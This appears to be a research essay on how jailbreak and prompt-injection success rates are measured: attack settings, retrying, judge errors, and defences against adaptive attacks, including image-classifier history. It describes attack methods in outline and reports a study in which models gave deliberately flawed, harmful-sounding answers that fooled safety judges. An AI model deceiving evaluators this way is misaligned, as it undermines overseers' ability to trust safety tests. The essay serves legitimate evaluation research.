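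Both measures also depend on which settings the researchers include. Maple and colleagues tested a second attack on Mistral-7B under 36 settings. The best scored 81% and the mean was 15.9%, which gives a VSM of 0.80. Union Coverage was 100%, because the attack succeeded on each of the 100 requests under at least one setting. The mean was low mostly because many settings hardly worked. Six settings that shared the most effective value of one parameter scored between 49% and 81%, with a mean of 65.7%. If the paper had covered only these six, the VSM would have been 0.19 and Union Coverage 95%, even though the attack and its best score would be the same.

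Authors could therefore lower their VSM by leaving out the bad settings, or raise their coverage by adding new ones. Maple and colleagues partly guard against this by asking authors to list every setting they tested and its ASR. That list is probably more useful than the VSM itself, since readers can use it to calculate the mean over whichever settings they consider realistic. They can't use it to calculate coverage, which depends on which requests succeeded under which settings, and papers rarely publish this.

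A competent attacker would use the best setting, which is a reason to report the best ASR. Maple and colleagues accept that this figure is meaningful and want to supplement it. Their mean ASR is an odd guide to risk, because few attackers pick their settings at random. It is more useful for comparing attacks, because new papers often test an older attack under only one setting. Suppose a paper reports that a carefully tuned new attack reaches 60% on Mistral-7B, and compares it with PAIR under an average setting. The new attack would seem 20 points better, although PAIR at its best is 9 points ahead.

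Maple and colleagues tested two attacks on three fairly small open models, leaving out the leading commercial systems because of the cost. Other attacks and stronger models may differ quite a lot in their sensitivity. On Llama-3.1-8B, the most resistant of the three models, the second attack's best setting scored only 17%, but its coverage over all 36 settings was 43%. A low score for the best setting therefore does not rule out further successes at other settings.

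### Requests that are not harmful

Even if a judge always recognises whether a model complied with a request, compliance is only a failure if the request was harmful. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests, ten in each of 16 categories, that were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any attack, the eight models complied with between 31% and 52% of them at the first attempt. In some categories, such as adult content, the rates without an attack were as high as 80% to 94%.

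Whether such rates mean that the models were very unsafe depends on the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read them and found that many were innocuous. One in the adult-content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. Answering either would not violate any reasonable reading of the policies.

They then compared each of the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The policy prohibited, among other things, campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Many of the requests asked whether the model could produce such materials, without naming a candidate, campaign or audience.

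The responses that Chu and colleagues published from another model, Llama 3, show what could count as a successful attack. Asked whether it could help produce a large number of posts for a political campaign, the model asked for more information. Asked for persuasive telephone scripts, it supplied a generic template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. It refused the one request that clearly called for a violation. Chu and colleagues had concluded that attacks in this category were most successful on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with a success rate over 0.80, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues' classification of the requests is a judgement, and somebody stricter might move several of the seven borderline requests into the first group, but the list would still contain requests that a safe system should answer.

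Harmless requests raise every system's ASR and hide differences between systems. Suppose 30 of 100 requests are harmless and two systems answer all of these. One system also complies with 5% of the harmful requests and the other with 10%. Their ASRs would be 33.5% and 37%, so the system that is twice as likely to comply with harmful requests would seem only slightly worse. The quickest way for either developer to improve its score would be to make its system refuse the harmless requests.

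Retrying adds to the problem, because a model that sometimes refuses a borderline request will probably answer it at least once in 50 attempts. The 0.83 from repeating plain requests came from this same list of 160, so it does not show that anyone could get dangerous help from Llama 2 for 83% of harmful goals just by asking again. The comparison with the best attack is less affected, since Chu and colleagues scored that attack on the same requests.

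### Attackers who do try again

Because real attackers can retry, best-of-K is a legitimate quantity to estimate, and for some threats a better one than the single-attempt rate. A VentureBeat article comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's security tests distinguishes a phishing campaign that reaches millions of people once each from a state-backed attacker who runs thousands of variations against one target. The single-attempt rate suits the phishing campaign, and a best-of-K rate with a large K suits the state-backed attacker.

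Testers should therefore treat K as part of the threat model and choose it to suit the attacker they have in mind. Somebody running an open model at home may risk little by retrying, but retrying against a monitored product is riskier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 notes that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection, and that attackers typically don't know the target system's details. For these reasons, the company describes its own adaptive tests, which allow many attempts per scenario, as deliberately permissive.

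Testers also need to define what counts as an attempt. In the comparison above, GCG's single response came after 500 steps of optimisation. An attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed within ten attempts than one who repeats the same message, so a best-of-10 rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states what the attacker may do between attempts.

Anthropic has reported results by number of attempts for about a year. In its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, attacks on the model while it operated a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with additional safeguards, according to VentureBeat. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* describes results from ten attempts in each of 129 web environments.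 Anthropic gave both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of environments in which at least one did.

The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 covers a newer Gray Swan benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes during a task. Anthropic reports these success rates:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
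| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Fable 5.1 did best at every number of attempts, so in this case the ranking doesn't depend on K, but the absolute attack success rate does. An attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Fable 5 about one time in fifteen, though someone who read only the first column might think the model was almost immune.

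Anthropic reports only five successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.02% to 0.16%. Even the top of this range is below the 0.4% for Opus 5, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. At 15 attempts, the success rate averaged 1.0%, but it was 4.1% when the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used other tools. For a customer who wants the model to operate a computer, the 4.1% is more relevant than the average.

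Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark results it reports in this card. This changes the distribution of goals, so a figure from an earlier card may not be comparable even at the same K. Among other companies' models, the best scored 9.2% at 15 attempts and most scored between 24% and 53%. Those models may have had different safeguards, though the gap is large. Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the table no longer describes its newest model.

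Secondary reports can easily lose these details. VentureBeat attributes the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for Opus 4.5 to coding environments, whereas The Decoder describes them as results from Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. In a table row for single-attempt ASR in coding, VentureBeat also lists the 4.7% next to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5% for its o1. The 89% came from other companies' tests of GPT-5 before OpenAI had patched it, and the 5% from a test for malicious code. The article warns that differences in attacks, attempts and success criteria make direct comparison difficult, but a reader who goes straight to the table may well rank the models by these percentages.

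## When the judge is wrong

Judges make mistakes, and these can change an ASR as much as the number of attempts can. A judge may count a failed attack as a success or miss a successful one. Neither attack authors nor developers have much incentive to look for the errors that favour them.

### How errors enter the rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly unsuccessful attacks that it counts as successes. If the true success rate is α, the judge correctly counts TPR × α of all responses and wrongly counts FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues therefore write

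expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

They apply this to two systems that attackers can break equally often, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

System B seems considerably easier to attack only because the judge flags more of its responses, harmful or not. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy for each system would not have revealed the problem, because the judge is equally accurate on both.

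If the judge had the same error rates on both systems, the expected gap between their measured ASRs would be (TPR − FPR) times the true gap. Such a judge understates the gap but keeps the systems in the right order, as long as its TPR is higher than its FPR. Apart from sampling error, the order can then be wrong only if the error rates differ between the systems.

Several teams have reported such differences. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team whose two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful output, but rarely made this mistake with other models. HarmBench's developers found that ASRs fell as responses got longer, perhaps because the judge's error rates depended on length. Huang and colleagues found that their judge was flagging responses that consisted only of special markers, such as the end-of-text marker, and had to filter these out. Error rates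 can also differ between attacks. An attack that confuses the target system may make it produce more nonsense, and if the judge mistakes some of it for harmful advice, the attack's ASR goes up.

False positives inflate ASR most under best-of-K scoring. Suppose a model never gives harmful output, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its responses. With one response per goal, the ASR is about 2%. With 100 responses per goal and independent errors, it rises to 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. To keep it below 5%, the judge's false positive rate would have to be about one in two thousand. Real errors probably cluster on certain requests, which would make the inflation smaller, but Nguyen and colleagues reasonably advise testing a judge on the whole procedure, including the choice among many responses, and not just on single responses.

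Retrying also lowers the share of counted successes that are real. Suppose a model complies half the time with two of ten harmful requests and never with the other eight. The judge catches every real success and wrongly flags 2% of the other responses. With one attempt per request, the expected ASR is 11.8% against a true rate of 10%, so about 85% of the counted successes are real. With 100 attempts per request and the same judge, the expected ASR is 89% against a true rate of 20%, so only about 22% of the counted successes are real.

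### From refusals to useful answers

The simplest judges search a response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count an attack as successful if they find none. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) argued that a judge should instead check whether the response is useful to the attacker. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a published ASR of 43% on GPT-4. The original paper showed what looked like the start of bomb-making instructions, but the complete responses that Souly and colleagues read were mostly vacuous or incoherent, with nothing an attacker could act on.

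They then paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks, and compared the median ratings with the scores of several judges on a scale from 0 to 1. The search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, and four judges based on language models overstated it by between 0.15 and 0.35. OpenAI's moderation tool understated it by 0.16. HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT's own judge had almost no average bias. Souly and colleagues also ranked the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The ranking by refusal phrases had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so attacks that ranked higher in one tended to rank lower in the other.

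Their explanation is that attacks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. To test this without refusals affecting the results, they applied 37 attacks to Dolphin, a model trained to answer harmful requests. The attacks that had been best at preventing refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin. They also applied the attacks to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o, and its scores tended to fall most under the same attacks. A judge that only checks for refusals gives an attack credit when the model answers, even if the attack has made the answer worse.

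StrongREJECT's judge is a language model that follows a written rubric and combines its ratings into one score:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. This is a much better proxy for usefulness than the absence of an apology. But a convincing answer may still be false, and the rubric doesn't require anybody to check it.

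This gap matters more now than it did in 2024. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) found that some advanced models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but contain subtle errors that make them useless. The tendency varied unpredictably, even within model families, and more capable models were better at it. The paper reports that these answers fooled every tested judge that looked only at the output. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could detect the dishonesty, but outside testers of a commercial system usually can't access that activity.

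Whether the judge is wrong to count such an answer as a success depends on how success is defined. The judge is right if the model only has to appear to go along with the request, but if it has to give useful help, the answer is a false positive and the ASR makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The developer and the attack author will presumably prefer different definitions. Human labels do not settle the matter either, unless the labellers know enough to spot the errors in the responses.

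### The same attacks under three judges

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues studied how much the choice of judge affects published comparisons. They ran eight attacks on three fairly small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 requests for each, and scored the results with three judges. The first searched for refusal phrases, and the second was the classifier from Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper. The third was a general language model, Qwen3-30B, following StrongREJECT's rubric, and they counted its scores above 0.5 as successes. The table combines the three models and gives the ASRs for four of the attacks and the mean for all eight.

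| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the rubric. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of Vicuna's 50 final responses just translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal and no help. Souly and colleagues had found much the same failure with Scots Gaelic two years earlier.

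Neither the classifier nor the rubric was consistently stricter. The classifier scored translation far higher than the rubric did, but counted no successes for DeepInception, where the rubric counted 56 in 150. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, because the judges may apply different definitions of success. The researchers had no human labels for individual responses, so they could not calculate any judge's TPR or FPR.

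The rubric-based judge is probably the best of the three, but it may also be wrong. Souly and colleagues validated the rubric with other models, and nobody has checked Qwen3-30B in this role. Qwen3-30B also helped to write the prompts for PAP, the attack that it then ranked first. On Vicuna it gave PAP a score of 100%, while the search for refusal phrases gave 92%. So for at least four requests, it counted a success even though every response contained a refusal phrase. The phrase search would be wrong if the model apologised and then helped, as models sometimes do. But under the rubric, the judge also has to choose the higher rating when in doubt, so its scores may be too high.

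A further experiment changed the attempts instead of the judge. On Vicuna, under the rubric, an attack based on rewriting requests had scored 64% and DeepInception 32%. Rewriting had used up to 25 responses per goal, from five searches, and DeepInception had used one. Nguyen and colleagues then allowed each attack up to five responses. DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%, reversing their ranking. The change also cut rewriting from five searches to one, and they caution that the experiment can't show how much of its fall came from fewer searches and how much from fewer responses.

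Their last experiment combined retrying with the choice of judge. They sent the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B in plain wording, 100 times each, using the default randomness setting of a popular program for running open models. With one response per request, the ASR had been 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses, it was 100% under refusal phrases, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. One of the researchers also read through responses and estimated that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success.

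If the estimate of 42% is roughly right, more than half of the successes counted by matching refusal phrases were false. Some responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. But Nguyen and colleagues call the estimate informal and say it rests on subjective judgement. They leave open how much of the increase reflects real compliance.

They tested three small models on 50 requests and ran the full experiment only once, so they claim no statistical significance and no general ranking of attacks. They adapted the attacks to their own equipment and did not try to reproduce the original papers' scores. These limits do not weaken the translation result much, because a gap of 93 percentage points on the same requests is far too large for sampling error to explain.

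### What human readers found

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected the human labels that the Oldenburg study lacks. They took 100 requests from HarmBench, applied five attacks to four open models, and obtained labels for 6,642 responses. They labelled 2,370 themselves and hired workers through a labelling company to label the rest. They checked 90 of the workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. A response counts as harmful if the model complied with the request, even if the information it gave was wrong.

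They then tested four widely used judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful according to the labels, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average the judges did only slightly better. HarmBench's classifier, for instance, correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Changing the threshold for classifying a response as harmful did not help much.

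These figures seem to contradict other tests of the same classifier. Souly and colleagues found it nearly unbiased. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026, not the Gao who studied reward models) found 90% accuracy on 596 responses that three people had labelled. Those responses came from the set that HarmBench's developers had built to validate the classifier, which may have raised its score.

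How Schwinn and colleagues selected responses probably explains much of the difference. To save money, they labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which any decent judge gets right. Suppose a test produces 900 plain refusals and 100 flagged responses, of which 50 are truly harmful. A second judge that recognises every refusal and guesses at random on the other 100 would be right about 95% of all responses, yet only about half of the successes it counted would be real. "Near chance" therefore fairly describes the judges' accuracy on difficult responses, which determine the ASR, but not their accuracy on everything a model produces. Because of the selection, we also can't use the audit to estimate how many harmful responses StrongREJECT's judge missed.

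The March 2026 version of the paper also mismatches its counts and percentages. Schwinn and colleagues report 1,437 harmful samples as "78%" and 5,205 harmless ones as "22%", but the counts give 22% harmful and 78% harmless. The counts are more likely to be right, because they also write that there were fewer samples at each higher level of harm. In that case, StrongREJECT's judge was wrong about nearly four in five of the labelled responses it had flagged. If the percentages are right instead, it was wrong about roughly one in five. The abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives only the total, so anyone using the split should check it against the published data.

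### Errors with and without pressure

A search for refusal phrases will count a translated request as a success no matter who runs the test, so this error alone is not a Goodhart effect. Optimisation pressure begins when an attack uses a judge's verdicts to decide which responses to keep or improve.

Schwinn and colleagues chose attacks that differ in how they use a judge. Best-of-N (BoN) attempts a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the response that a judge rates as most harmful. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's verdicts to improve the attack as it runs. The researchers class the other three attacks, including ordinary GCG, as independent of the judge, although they describe one of these, PAIR, as also using a judge's feedback. They stress that the designers of these attacks were not trying to exploit judges.

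BoN provides the best evidence that selection matters. In one comparison it had the highest ASR of all the attacks, but it dropped to last place when Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of counted successes that are real. The earlier example with ten requests would lead us to expect this from an attack that makes thousands of attempts.

There is less evidence on attacks that learn from a judge. For Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge ranked a harmful response above a harmless one 64% of the time when the responses came from GCG, and 48% when they came from GCG-REINFORCE. The drop is consistent with the idea that optimising on a judge's verdicts makes responses harder to judge, but it was measured with only one judge and one model. Responses to plain requests, which involve no optimisation, were also among the hardest to judge for this model.

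Schwinn and colleagues also tracked responses over the course of optimisation and found no clear rise in how harmful people found them. The judges' scores did not rise consistently either, so the second condition of the test isn't clearly met, and this may not be a pure Goodhart effect, where the score rises without progress towards the goal. The labels also cover only flagged responses. An attack might have produced more of these as it ran, and so been more successful, without any single response becoming more harmful. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that attacks mainly work by preventing refusals and do little to make the content more harmful.

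The audit cannot fully separate the judge's ordinary error from the error added by selection, because StrongREJECT's judge had selected every response in it, including those to plain requests. A cleaner test would have people label a random sample of all responses before any selection, and then a sample of the responses that the attack finally submits. False positives in the first sample would show the judge's ordinary error, and any increase in the second would show the error added by selection.

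### Correcting the rate

The simplest correction, which Schwinn and colleagues used and Gao also recommends, is to multiply the ASR by the judge's precision. Gao's data show when this works. People judged about 45% of the 596 responses to be harmful. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the precision, recall (another name for the TPR) and accuracy that Gao reports for each judge.

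| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% | 3% |

Depending on the judge, the same responses give an ASR from 3% to 53%. The correction brings the estimate from HarmBench's classifier close to the true 45% but moves the other three slightly further away. Multiplying by precision removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed, which were the main problem with the three general language models. These were small models with a prompt Gao had not tuned, so larger ones might miss far fewer.

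A judge's precision also depends on how many attacks succeed, so the precision measured in one test can be badly wrong for another, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Gao's figures imply that HarmBench's classifier had an FPR of about 16%. With the same TPR and FPR on a safer system with a true success rate of 5%, it would report an ASR of about 20%, and only about a quarter of the successes it counted would be real. Multiplying that 20% by the old precision of 83.5% would give 17%, more than three times the true rate.

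Solving the equation for the expected ASR gives a correction that takes both kinds of error into account:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Its result is quite sensitive to the judge's FPR when the ASR is low. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 90% reports an ASR of 10%. The true rate is 9.1% if the judge's FPR is 2%, 5.9% if it is 5%, and 2.4% if it is 8%.

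The MLCommons benchmark shows what can happen when a judge's error rates are measured on different responses from the ones it scores. Maple and colleagues tested their judge, a pipeline of several language models, against human labels. It missed 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. They had tuned it to miss few harmful responses, which tends to produce more false positives. As long as a judge's TPR is above its FPR, its expected ASR can't be lower than the FPR, so with these error rates even a perfectly safe system should score about 38%. But in the benchmark the judge flagged only 11% of responses to plain requests and 19% of responses under attack. Applying the formula to these figures would give impossible true rates of −59% and −42%.

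The judge must therefore have had a much lower FPR on the benchmark than on the calibration set. Maple and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the calibration set had 859 responses from 15 seed prompts, ten attacks and twelve systems, while the benchmark used far more seed prompts, fewer systems and some different attacks. Plain refusals may account for much of the gap. If four in five of the benchmark's safe responses were plain refusals, and the judge never misjudged those, an FPR of 37.9% on the rest would give an overall FPR of 7.6%.

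The human labels are also uncertain. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses, with a reliability of 0.88 for the final verdict, and a single person labelled nearly all the others. Maple and colleagues use relative grades, which compare each system with a reference system, to offset some of the judge's error. This works best if the judge treats all systems alike, and they acknowledge that it may not. The large change in the judge's FPR between two sets of responses is good reason to doubt that it does.

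Even small changes in style can alter a judge's error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changes to features such as formatting raised the share of harmful responses that a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points, even though the harmful content stayed intact. The safest course is to label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged responses from the test itself, for each combination of system and attack. This takes many labels. Measuring a false positive rate of 5% to within three percentage points takes about 200 truly unsuccessful responses. For eight systems and eleven attacks, that comes to 17,600 labels, about twenty times as many as MLCommons had.

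Schwinn and colleagues propose a less demanding remedy: collect several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first, so that at least one is more likely to be harmful. This helps if a person then reads them, because they may all be false positives for the same reason. In the earlier example of a perfectly safe model and a judge with an FPR of 2%, 10,000 attempts at one request would produce about 200 flagged responses, none of them harmful.

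A tester could instead require a minimum number of flagged responses before counting a goal as met. For the safe model with 100 attempts per goal, requiring five would cut the ASR from 87% to about 5%. But this rule would also miss rare but real successes. A model with a 1% chance of truly complying on each attempt would comply at least once in 63% of 100-attempt tests, but the goal would count as met in only about 18% of all such tests under the stricter rule. The threshold also has to rise with the number of attempts.

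Combining judges works well only if they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, would be wrong only about 10% of the time by majority vote. Schwinn and colleagues found that real judges tend to make the same mistakes. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, and their average score did not clearly track the human ratings. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%, far below chance. If the errors had been independent, it would have stayed near its usual level of just over 50%.

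Schwinn and colleagues also published ReliableBench, a set of the 41 requests out of 100 on which the judges were most accurate. The judges' average accuracy was 57% on all 100 requests and 70% on these 41, so three in ten verdicts were still wrong. Part of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy. Restricting a test to these requests also changes what it measures. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence, so a test made of easily judged requests could leave out harms that matter.

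## Defences tested on fixed attacks

The choice of attacks can also produce a low ASR, even with a perfect judge and a sensible number of attempts. The tester chooses a fixed attack set before testing a defence and doesn't change it in response to that defence. The defence may stop those attacks for reasons that don't carry over to any others. Developers can fit a defence to a fixed set knowingly, by training on it, or unknowingly, by trying ideas until one scores well. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is designed or optimised against the particular defence.

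The longest record of this problem comes from image classifiers, which researchers were attacking and defending for years before chatbots became common.

### Small changes to pictures

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "cat" or "ship". An adversarial example is a slightly altered picture that the classifier gets wrong although it got the original right. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it precisely. If x is the original picture and c its correct class, an altered picture z is an adversarial example when

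class(z) ≠ c and d(x, z) ≤ ε,

where d measures the difference between the two pictures and ε is the perturbation bound, the largest change the attacker may make. The most common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Its usual bound lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people rarely notice.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right however an attacker changes them within the bound. Testers can't try every change, so they run a set of attacks and measure the share of pictures on which every attack fails. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on more pictures.

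### Defences that blocked the search

Most attacks on classifiers use gradients. They calculate which small changes would increase the classifier's error fastest, make those changes and repeat. A defence can stop this search by making the gradients useless, for instance by adding randomness. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attack no longer finds them, so the measured robust accuracy goes up.

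Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on gradients being useless to attackers, some by design and some by accident. The researchers used attacks that worked around this and broke six completely and one partly, under the threat model in each defence's own paper.

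They also listed five warning signs of useless gradients. One is that an attack with no access to the model's internals does better than an attack with full access. They cautioned that the signs might not catch every case. According to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022), researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test and counted a defence as sound if it showed none of the five signs.

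In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested on adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented every one, although almost all had come with an adaptive test. The developers had often reused an attack adapted to somebody else's defence, which was in effect a fixed attack on their own.

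Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they selected, but this doesn't show how often defences fail in general, because they chose the thirteen to illustrate different strategies. They did report on every defence they had selected, and the developers of twelve acknowledged that the new attacks worked (the developers of the other didn't reply to the first message). The developers had a conflict of interest when they tested their own defences, because a researcher who breaks their own defence may no longer have a paper to publish.

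### A standard test and its limits

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a standard test that does not need to be adjusted for each defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a defence as having failed on an image if any of them succeeds. When they tested 49 models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, where the two figures differed by only 0.03 percentage points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

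The drops were uneven enough to change the ranking of defences. Adversarial training creates new adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the classifier to get them right. A well-known version from 2018 had a reported robust accuracy of 47.0%, which AutoAttack lowered to 44.0%. A 2020 defence by Zhang and Xu fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.5%, so anyone choosing between the two by their published figures would have picked the weaker one.

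Another model was 89.5% accurate under one of AutoAttack's four attacks and 0.0% accurate under another. A paper that used only the first attack would have presented the defence as highly robust, even though it gave no protection against the second.

AutoAttack is a strong but fixed test, and its success gave developers a reason to design defences that score well on it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To keep the test reliable, they exclude classifiers whose gradients are zero, classifiers with random components, and classifiers that run an optimisation each time they process an image. They believe these features often make standard attacks fail without adding much robustness.

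The exclusions did not remove every problem. One admitted model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and a simple adaptation, which ran one of the four attacks from 30 starting points instead of one, reduced it to 7.40%. Even the new standard test had therefore overstated the model's robust accuracy by more than a factor of two. Tramèr and colleagues describe the defence as deliberately designed to hide gradients. Its developers had not tuned it to AutoAttack, because it already existed when Croce and Hein first tried AutoAttack on it, but they had designed it against the kind of attack that most testers used.

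Croce and colleagues responded with an automatic warning, which appears when the one attack that doesn't use gradients does noticeably better than the other three. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, to prevent "potential overadaptation of new defenses to AutoAttack". It adds that adaptive tests take a lot of time and cannot, by definition, be standardised. A leaderboard must therefore use either the same test for every defence or tests adapted to each defence's weaknesses, or report results from both, as RobustBench does where possible.

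Researchers can also fit attacks too closely to the models they test them on. For years they compared new attacks on the same two well-known robust models. On one of these, the best attack beat the second best by 0.03 percentage points, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become fitted to the two models.

### A defence that did well on AutoAttack

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere". It feeds the network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of the network's layers. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) retested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes.

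| Test | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

They used only 100 pictures from each collection, so the 10.9% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, but that is small compared with the drop of more than 50 points from AutoAttack's figure. They used only known techniques, and as they added these one after another, the accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 61.8% to 54.0%, 32.6%, 27.5% and finally about 11%. The first two figures come from standard attacks, and the later ones from attacks adapted to the defence. A developer who had stopped at 32.6% or 27.5% could honestly have reported an adaptive test and still greatly overstated the defence's robustness.

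An existing check would have given reason to doubt the original evaluation. The check changes the model so that every picture is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then tests whether the attack finds it. The attack used in the original evaluation found it only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were little evidence of robustness.

The first version of the re-test report by Zhang and colleagues contained a bug that let the attack make changes up to ten times larger than the bound. Fort, whose defence they were attacking, found the bug, and they corrected the results. They now recommend saving the altered pictures and checking them with a separate program, which works because the size of a change can be calculated. If judging the attack had depended on a disputed idea of harm, the argument about whether it had broken the rules might have gone on much longer.

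### The leaderboard in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard in July 2026. The best had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, up from about 66.6% for the leader in 2021. The models date from 2018 onwards, but none was published after 2024. In March 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still described adversarial examples as an unsolved problem after a decade, and networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

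*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) holds the record. It modified the previous leader, which scored 73.71%, by adding an operation that suppresses small variations in the classifier's internal signals. This raised the score on AutoAttack by 1.57 points. The operation may make the classifier more robust, or it may interfere with AutoAttack's four attacks in particular. Testing the classifier with an attack designed around the operation could show which explanation is right.

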